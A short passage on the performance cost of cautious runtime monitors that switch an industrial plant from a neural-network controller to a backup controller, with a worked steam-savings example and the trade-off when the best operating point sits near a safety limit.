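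Cautious switching also reduces performance. A monitor that allows for sensor errors, delays and an imperfect plant model will sometimes override a network that was about to act correctly. The loss may be small if the network normally stays well away from the limits. If a network uses 10% less steam than its backup controller, and the backup runs 5% of the time, the plant still saves 9.5%. But if the best operating point is close to a limit, the monitor may intervene constantly, which removes much of the benefit. Engineers can then reduce the safety margin by using more accurate sensors or a better plant model, or accept lower production.
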